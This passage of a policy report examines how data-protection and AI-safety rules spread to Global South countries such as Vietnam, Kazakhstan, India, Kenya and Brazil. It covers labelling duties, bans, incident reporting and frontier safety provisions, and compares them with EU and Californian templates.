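The strongest argument for copying is that a statute gives people a claim they can take to court, even when the regulator is weak. In October 2021 Kenya's High Court halted the roll-out of a national digital identity card because the government had not first carried out the data protection impact assessment required by a 2019 act, which borrowed heavily from the GDPR. The regulator was less than a year old at the time. A voluntary guideline recommending the same assessment would have given the court a much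 weaker basis for halting the roll-out.

Governments can also enforce a law later, when they have the staff, as several did with data protection. But Chowdhury and Das argue that an unenforced framework misleads citizens into thinking they are protected and misleads investors about the rules. Officials can also suddenly apply an unused law to a critic or a rival while ignoring everyone else. This is less likely if the law sets a public date for each duty to take effect and the budget funds the regulator by then.

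### Ways to lower the burden

Governments can assign enforcement to existing regulators. Indonesia's financial regulator, which already inspects banks, issued guidance on their use of AI in 2025. Uruguay took a similar approach for platform workers, such as delivery riders. Its 2025 law requires companies to disclose automated monitoring and explain in writing any automated decision that affects working conditions, including dismissal. The law also covers pay, hours and accidents, which labour officials know how to check. Adams and colleagues describe the law's contents but not its results.

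This approach leaves gaps between sectors. A general-purpose chatbot, for example, has no obvious regulator. Chowdhury and Das would set up one well-funded body and have the government focus on two or three sectors at first. They would also train civil servants before agencies start using AI, and let government databases exchange data. The two approaches can work together if the central body employs the engineers and lends them to the bank or labour inspectors.

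Peru and Vietnam are phasing in duties, but most of their deadlines are still to come, so it is too early to judge either. Phasing helps only if the government uses the time to hire people, because otherwise the regulator will be just as unprepared on the later date.

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The World Bank lists sandboxes among four ways of governing AI, alongside self-regulation, soft law and binding law. The data protection authorities of Colombia and Brazil have both opened sandboxes for AI projects. Officials can use a sandbox to learn about a technology before they write detailed rules, but it handles only a few companies at a time and needs staff who can judge the tests. The number of companies admitted is therefore weak evidence of whether a sandbox worked. A better measure would be whether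 the regulator later changed a rule because of what it learned.

Small states could share a regulator. Five eastern Caribbean countries have done this in telecoms since 2000, through an authority called ECTEL. Its specialists review licence applications and advise on policy, while each government keeps the final decision. The arrangement has lasted, which suggests that small states will pool technical work if they keep formal control. No region appears to have tried this for AI, although one team of engineers could test a foreign model for all the countries that use it.

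### Evidence of changed behaviour

To show that a borrowed rule changed behaviour, a researcher would need to find a company or public body that acted differently after the rule took effect. It would also help to show that the same company made no such change in countries without the rule. New policies and training courses would not be enough evidence.

Surveys provide only weak evidence. In one survey reported by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 60% of organisations named the GDPR as a regulatory influence in 2025, down from 65% a year earlier, while 12% reported no regulatory influence. A company can name a law as an influence without having changed a product, and these figures don't separate the GDPR's effect from that of the laws copied from it.

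Brazil's data protection law, which is modelled on Europe's, offers much better evidence. In July 2024 Brazil's regulator ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilian users' personal data, and Meta suspended some of its AI features in the country. The regulator lifted the order in late August, and training resumed, after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier for them to object and leave out data from under-18s. Meta had not offered these terms before the order. It had paused similar training in Europe in June at a regulator's request but had gone ahead in Brazil, so the change in Brazil was not simply part of a worldwide policy.

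There seems to be no comparable case yet for borrowed AI statutes, and there has hardly been time for one. Peru's regulation requires human review of AI systems and sets staggered deadlines, so researchers could compare how often organisations can document such a review before and after their own deadline, using those with later deadlines as a control group. They would need to start collecting data soon, because no control group will be left once the last duties begin in 2030.

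## Which AI safety rules spread, and which do not?

Experience with data protection, cybercrime and platform law suggests that a provision spreads more easily under four conditions. The first is that drafters already have a text containing it, as southern African ministries had with the ITU's cybercrime offences. The second is that it adds to the state's power, or at least places little burden on the state. The third is that an outside body rewards it, as the EU rewards some data protection laws with adequacy decisions. The fourth is that an ordinary regulator can apply it without hiring engineers.

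The table applies these conditions to eight provisions that matter for AI safety. The main frontier safety duties, which fall on developers of the most capable models, are publishing a safety framework, testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. A safety framework is a developer's plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. A compute threshold applies a duty to any model trained with more than a set number of calculations. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models.

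| Provision | Template at hand? | Effect on the state | Outside reward? | Can an ordinary regulator apply it? | Spread in the Global South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling of AI-made content | Yes, from the EU and China | Adds power over content, costs little | No | Visible labels yes, hidden marks hardly | In force in China, India, Vietnam and Kazakhstan |
| Banned uses | Yes, from the EU | Cheap, but some bans limit the police | No | Mostly | In force in Peru, Vietnam and Kazakhstan |
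| Impact assessments | Yes, from the EU | Expensive to review | No | Only with trained staff | Mostly in bills; compulsory for public bodies in Peru |
| Incident reporting | Yes, from the EU and cybersecurity rules | Cheap, brings information | No | Yes, once the law defines an incident | In force in Vietnam, partly in India |
| Published safety frameworks | Yes, since 2025, from California and the EU | Cheap, adds little power | No | It can collect them but hardly judge them | None found |
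| Tests for dangerous abilities | Partly, in an EU code of practice | Expensive | No | No | In a Vietnamese draft, then removed |
| Compute thresholds | Yes, from the EU, South Korea and California | Cheap | No | Only with developers' own figures | None found |
| Safety institutes | Yes, from Britain | Needs scarce specialists, adds little power | A place in an international network | Not applicable | India and Singapore |

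The conditions fit labelling and tests for dangerous abilities well. This only weakly confirms the conditions, because they come from earlier borrowing by some of the same governments. Outside rewards are almost absent from AI law, so their importance cannot be judged from it. Incident reporting fits worst, since it meets three of the four conditions but has hardly spread.

### Labels for AI-made content

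China was early to require labels on synthetic content. Since January 2020, its rules for online audio and video have required conspicuous labels on unreal recordings made with techniques such as deep learning. In January 2023 it extended labelling to other synthetic content. It then issued separate labelling measures in a notice dated 14 March 2025, according to *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025). These measures took effect that September and cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, according to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026). They require a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and platforms must check uploads for the hidden label.

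The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act required people who make deepfakes with AI to disclose that the content is AI-generated. The final Act added a duty on providers to mark AI output in a "machine-readable format". Those duties took effect only in August 2026, as *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes, so three countries that began labelling after China still started before the EU.

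| Place | In force | Content covered | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | January 2026 | Images, video, audio and text that imitate a person or show events that never happened | Owners and holders of the AI system |
| India | February 2026 | Realistic synthetic audio and visuals | Platforms and AI tools |
| Vietnam | March 2026 | Hidden marks on audio, images and video; visible notices on confusing content, including text | Providers for the marks, deployers for the notices |
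| EU | August 2026 | Hidden marks on all four kinds of content; disclosure of deepfakes and some text | Providers for the marks, deployers for the disclosure |

Vietnam copied its labelling article, probably from the EU's AI Act. For films and art, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires labelling with "no obstruction to the display, performance, or enjoyment of the work". The EU's Act asks for disclosure that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". South Korea's AI act has a similar exception, so the wording alone doesn't show which law Vietnam copied, but Vietnam also divides the work between providers and deployers as the EU does, which suggests the EU was the source. VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a state news report, names both the EU and South Korea as models for the law's safeguards.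 The drafters made one sensible change by leaving text out of the duty to add hidden marks, which are much harder to keep in text than in images.

Kazakhstan probably borrowed from Europe too, though less closely. Like China's measures, its law requires both a machine-readable mark and a warning for users. But another article allows AI training on published works unless the author objects "in machine-readable form", which is how the EU's 2019 copyright directive works. That makes a European source more likely for the labels as well. The fine for an individual who fails to tell people about AI-made content is 64,875 tenge, about $130, for a first offence, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*.

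India seems to have developed its rules for labelling synthetic content independently of China. In March 2024 its technology ministry advised platforms to give such content a "permanent unique metadata or identifier", a year before China's detailed measures. The February 2026 rules keep that idea and add it to the country's existing system of platform liability. One requirement does resemble China's measures. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and then check the answer. India published its draft in October 2025, seven weeks after the Chinese measures took effect. But YouTube had been asking creators the same question since 2024, so both governments could have turned company practice into law. The Indian draft also required a label covering at least 10% of the picture. The final rules dropped that figure, but it would be easy to recognise if another country copied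 it into a bill.

Russia appears to have no general labelling duty in force. In November 2025, members of the State Duma introduced a bill that would require a visible notice and a machine-readable mark on AI-made video, but the law Russia passed in July 2026 mainly concerns who builds and controls large models.

China and the EU most likely arrived separately at the idea of labelling AI-generated content, as deepfakes spread and companies developed watermarks, and smaller countries then copied the wording. *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) lists the Chinese and European rules alongside a 2023 American executive order that also covered labelling. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025.

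The duty to mark AI-generated content has spread without a reliable way to check the marks. The EU's AI Act doesn't require anyone independent of the company to audit the marks or test them under a shared method. Neither the EU nor China requires tests of whether detection works equally well across languages. A Vietnamese official can see whether a video has a visible label, but needs the developer's detection tool to find many hidden marks. Visible labels are therefore most likely to work where regulators are small.

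### Bans with room for the state

Kazakhstan's list of banned AI capabilities follows the EU's closely. Both texts cover AI that classifies people "over a certain period of time based on their social behaviour" or on known, inferred or predicted characteristics (the Kazakh translation has "assumed"). Both ban manipulating people through subconscious techniques and exploiting their age, disability or social situation. Kazakhstan's drafters could have taken these bans directly from the EU or through the CIS model law, which also banned some systems.

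The differences favour the state. Kazakhstan allows both social scoring and detecting people's emotions without their consent "in cases provided for by the laws", so parliament can authorise either with an ordinary statute. Its list of bans does not include live facial recognition in public.

Vietnam's ministry started with rules closer to Europe's. Its September 2025 draft prohibited real-time biometric identification in public places without safeguards, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The final law omits that ban but prohibits fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order. As with platform rules, governments dropped the provisions that limited their own agencies.

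Staffing also affects which rules governments keep when they borrow a law. Kazakhstan's article on managing risk reproduces most of the EU's, including the phrase about "appropriate and targeted" measures. The EU's article also makes companies evaluate risks using data collected after the product goes on sale, which requires a separate monitoring system. Kazakhstan left that step out and told companies to update their risk assessments once a year, which they can do without learning anything new about their products.

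### A mapping of twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey of rules on general-purpose AI outside the two leading countries. It covers 19 countries and territories and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Researchers searched official sources in June and July 2026 for rules in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning or monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. An AI model proposed many of the classifications, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results. When a completed search found no rule, the team recorded that too, which most trackers of AI law do not do.

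They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions covered at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. These are the results for nine of the jurisdictions:

| Jurisdiction | Areas covered, out of four | Legal force | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4 | 18 binding provisions, in electoral, judicial and criminal rules | General AI bill still pending |
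| India | 4 | One binding document, on platforms | One provision on risk assessment |
| Singapore | 4 | Mostly guidance | One provision on risk assessment |
| Kenya | 4 | Nothing binding | One reporting provision, a promise in its AI strategy |
| United Arab Emirates | 3 | Binding only in a Dubai financial zone | No incident reporting |
| Chile | 3 | One pending bill | No incident reporting |
| Nigeria | 2 | One pending bill | No bans or incident reporting |
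| Peru | 1 | A binding criminal law | Bans only |
| South Africa | 0 | Nothing | Withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 |

The survey counted only provisions aimed at general-purpose AI or its particular risks, so these scores don't measure how strictly a country regulates AI in general. Peru's 2025 regulation, for example, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for high-risk systems, but general rules like these didn't count. Schwab and colleagues also based their four areas partly on the EU's AI Act, which gave the EU an advantage.

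The results on model testing are the most useful for AI safety. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, only six are binding, and in 90 the organisation tests its own model or system. Just two, one from the EU's code of practice and one from Britain's AI Security Institute, call for measuring how much a model adds to what a user could already do, which is the central question in assessing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. According to the abstract, only the EU has a binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models, but the findings also list an article of South Korea's act.

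Governments also banned uses more often than abilities. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 concern what somebody does with AI, 24 concern what a system can do and 13 concern a harmful result. One prohibition covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive hacking, though the survey excluded defence and national security rules, which might contain such bans. Adding a ban on an AI use is easy because criminal law already prohibits most harmful uses, while a ban on an ability needs somebody who can test for it.

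Safety institutes employ such people, so they look like an exception. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. India's institute has no enforcement powers. A government can create an institute for the cost of some salaries, without committing to anything, and can gain a place in the international network of institutes. Kenya joined that network without an AI law.

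Incident reporting was the weakest area. Only three of the 27 provisions found in the survey set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it, and two of those three were European. Many governments used existing channels for reporting AI incidents. India, for example, added AI-assisted hacking to the events that organisations must report to its cybersecurity agency within six hours. This approach costs little, but these channels cover only the harms they were built for. If a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, that is neither a data breach nor a cyberattack, so there may be no duty to report it. Because AI incidents are hard to define, this duty spread less than the four conditions would suggest.

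Article 12 of Vietnam's AI law requires developers and providers to notify the authorities of serious AI incidents. Schwab and colleagues found no provider outside the EU with a binding duty to report such incidents, but the sample did not include Vietnam or Kazakhstan, which both have general AI laws in force. Vietnam's duty also covers events "likely to cause" significant damage, so some near misses count. The law sets no deadline for reporting, and according to Baker McKenzie (2026), the government still had to clarify the reporting thresholds, among other points.

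### Frontier safety duties in the pending bills

Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted general AI bills with compulsory duties. Schwab and colleagues describe these bills as the only texts outside the EU that would bind providers to all three of evaluation, large-scale risk assessment and incident reporting. Their results support this only for Brazil, since they found no reporting duty in Chile's or Nigeria's bill, and found Kenya's in its strategy rather than its bill.

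Brazil's bill comes closest to a frontier safety law. In the Senate's version, developers of general-purpose systems with "systemic risk" would have to document tests for foreseeable risks before release. But the bill defines systemic risk by its effect on fundamental rights, so the term could cover discrimination as well as weapons, and it has no compute threshold. It requires reports of serious incidents and lets a regulator set the deadline.

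Chile's bill has four provisions that make evaluation compulsory for providers and deployers. Nigeria's 2025 digital economy bill, which is separate from the AI bills in the country's House of Representatives, would require providers to assess risks and let a regulator accredit AI auditors. The Nigerian bill defines generative AI by what it produces, so it doesn't single out the most capable models.

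Kenya's bill was new in February 2026. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) lists risk and human rights assessments for high-risk systems, a public register, an AI commissioner and fines of up to five million shillings (about $39,000). Providers would also have to assess the effect of AI on jobs, which the EU's AI Act does not require. The digest mentions no safety framework, compute threshold, test for dangerous abilities or duty on developers to report incidents. The bill's definitions, reproduced in a review by the law firm Oraro, include generative AI and synthetic media but not general-purpose or frontier models. Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine* reports that providers of high-risk systems would have to label AI-made media.

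Ngugi (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that a Senate committee had rejected even this bill in October because its penalties and compliance rules might stifle local innovation. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill. Much of Kenya's coverage in the July survey may therefore disappear.

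Vietnam offers the best evidence that a country borrowing another's AI law may drop the duties for frontier models. Its September 2025 draft copied the EU's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers of these models would have had to carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protect the models against hackers and report incidents. A later draft cut the obligations for general-purpose models, according to MLex's *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms*. The law that the National Assembly passed on 10 December did not include the systemic-risk category. It also dropped fines based on a company's revenue, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* (2025).

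The ministry therefore had the template available and had already copied it. Vietnam kept incident reporting, which an official can administer through a website, and dropped compulsory adversarial testing, which needs specialists. That fits the fourth condition, but the headline about foreign firms suggests another cause. A country that wants investment from large AI companies has reason to drop the duties that fall mainly on them.

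Kazakhstan's law is unusual in leaving room for rules on frontier AI. It defines a class of highly autonomous systems whose decisions people cannot correct or cancel, and leaves the special rules for building and running them to other laws. The definition is close to what safety researchers call loss of control. These systems do not yet face any special testing or reporting requirements.

### Why some smaller AI industries face stricter bills

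Japan, Singapore, India and Canada have larger AI industries than Kenya or Nigeria and mostly prefer voluntary rules. Schwab and colleagues wonder whether countries with larger AI industries set less ambitious rules, but say they cannot tell from their survey.

There are good reasons to doubt this. South Korea has a large AI industry and a binding law, as do France and Germany through the EU, while South Africa had no rules that counted. A bill also shows what its sponsor wants, which may differ from what the government will accept. A nominated senator introduced Kenya's bill, and a committee stopped it. In Chile, an expert told the researchers that companies, academics and campaigners had all opposed the government's text at public hearings.

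A simpler explanation is who the rules would burden. In Canada, strict duties on model developers fall mostly on local companies, and another expert attributed the country's preference for sector-by-sector rules over a general AI law to the aim of commercialising AI. In Kenya, such duties fall mostly on foreign companies, which makes them politically easy to propose. They become harder to propose once local start-ups realise that the same bill covers them.

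Voluntary rules can also have more force than their legal form suggests. When Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, the industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. An ordinary regulator achieved this without waiting for the AI bill. Getting a foreign laboratory to test for biological risks this way would be much harder, since the agency could not check what the laboratory reported.

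### California and New York as templates

Until 2025, the only binding frontier safety rules a drafter could copy were one part of the EU's long AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is much shorter. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. All developers of these models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same approach but sets a general reporting deadline of 72 hours.

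These laws should be easy to borrow because they are in English, apply to only a few companies and require the regulator mainly to receive documents. They also contain distinctive details that make copies easier to trace. California defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A bill with both figures and the phrase "critical safety incident" would almost certainly derive from California's law or from one based on it.

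No published Global South bill appears to use either act. Most were written too early to do so, since the main Brazilian and Chilean texts are older than Senate Bill 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025. Kenya's bill came five months after that, and Colombia's Bill 025 came later still. Both follow the European pattern of regulating AI by where it is used, but two bills are too few to show that drafters looked at the American laws and rejected them.

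The compute threshold alone would be poor evidence of borrowing. South Korea also uses 10^26 operations, but that number was already in the American executive order of 2023. South Korea also requires a model to be state-of-the-art and to pose a severe risk, while the EU presumes systemic risk from 10^25 operations and lets the developer argue otherwise. A model between the two thresholds can count as a systemic risk in the EU and fall outside South Korea's rule. A country that copied either number would also need a way to update it, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computing power.

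### Do frontier duties need to spread?

Arguably, AI safety rules do not spread, since most countries have little reason to copy them. Few countries host a frontier developer, and a company that makes a model safer for California or the EU usually makes the same model safer for everyone. Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda, who argues that the measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so it would be expensive for developers who sign it to build a less safe version for other markets. Repeating the tests in Nairobi or Hanoi would take up the time of scarce specialists and might reveal nothing new.

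Christoph points out that companies can use the same model in every country and still vary the documents they give each government. A developer could give European officials a full account of its tests and Kenyan officials almost nothing. Kenyans would then get most of the protection, but their government couldn't see the evidence for it.

Open-weight models strengthen the case against relying on foreign law. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download a model, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot see. European and US laws may have little effect on a developer that does no business in either place. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Introduces an AI Bill That Proposes an AI Commissioner* that many Kenyan developers adapt open models built elsewhere and cannot document how the original developer trained them. They could not have supplied the original developer's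 safety tests either.

But copying California's law would not solve this problem. A start-up that adapts a model uses a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations and earns far less than $500 million, so the main duties would not apply to it. No government can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Vietnam's rules do cover such start-ups, because they define a developer to include anyone who fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose) and has direct control over it. A Vietnamese company that adapts a foreign model must therefore report serious incidents, even though it knows little about the original training.

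The case for spreading AI safety duties is strongest for incident reporting, because locally adapted models cause harm in places that foreign regulators don't monitor. The case is weaker for compute thresholds and tests for dangerous abilities. These work best before release and require specialists that most ministries lack, so those ministries need access to the results instead.

A government could get some of that access with a short clause requiring large developers to send its regulator the safety frameworks and incident reports they already file in California or the EU. The extra cost would be small because the documents exist, and a cybersecurity agency could receive them. The government could also share reports of local incidents with the EU's AI Office, as Schwab and colleagues suggest, because that office can demand changes to a model or its withdrawal from the European market. Schwab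 and colleagues warn, however, that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda in such arrangements. The clause would also be hard to enforce against a company that only publishes model weights, since it may have no local office to fine and no service to suspend.
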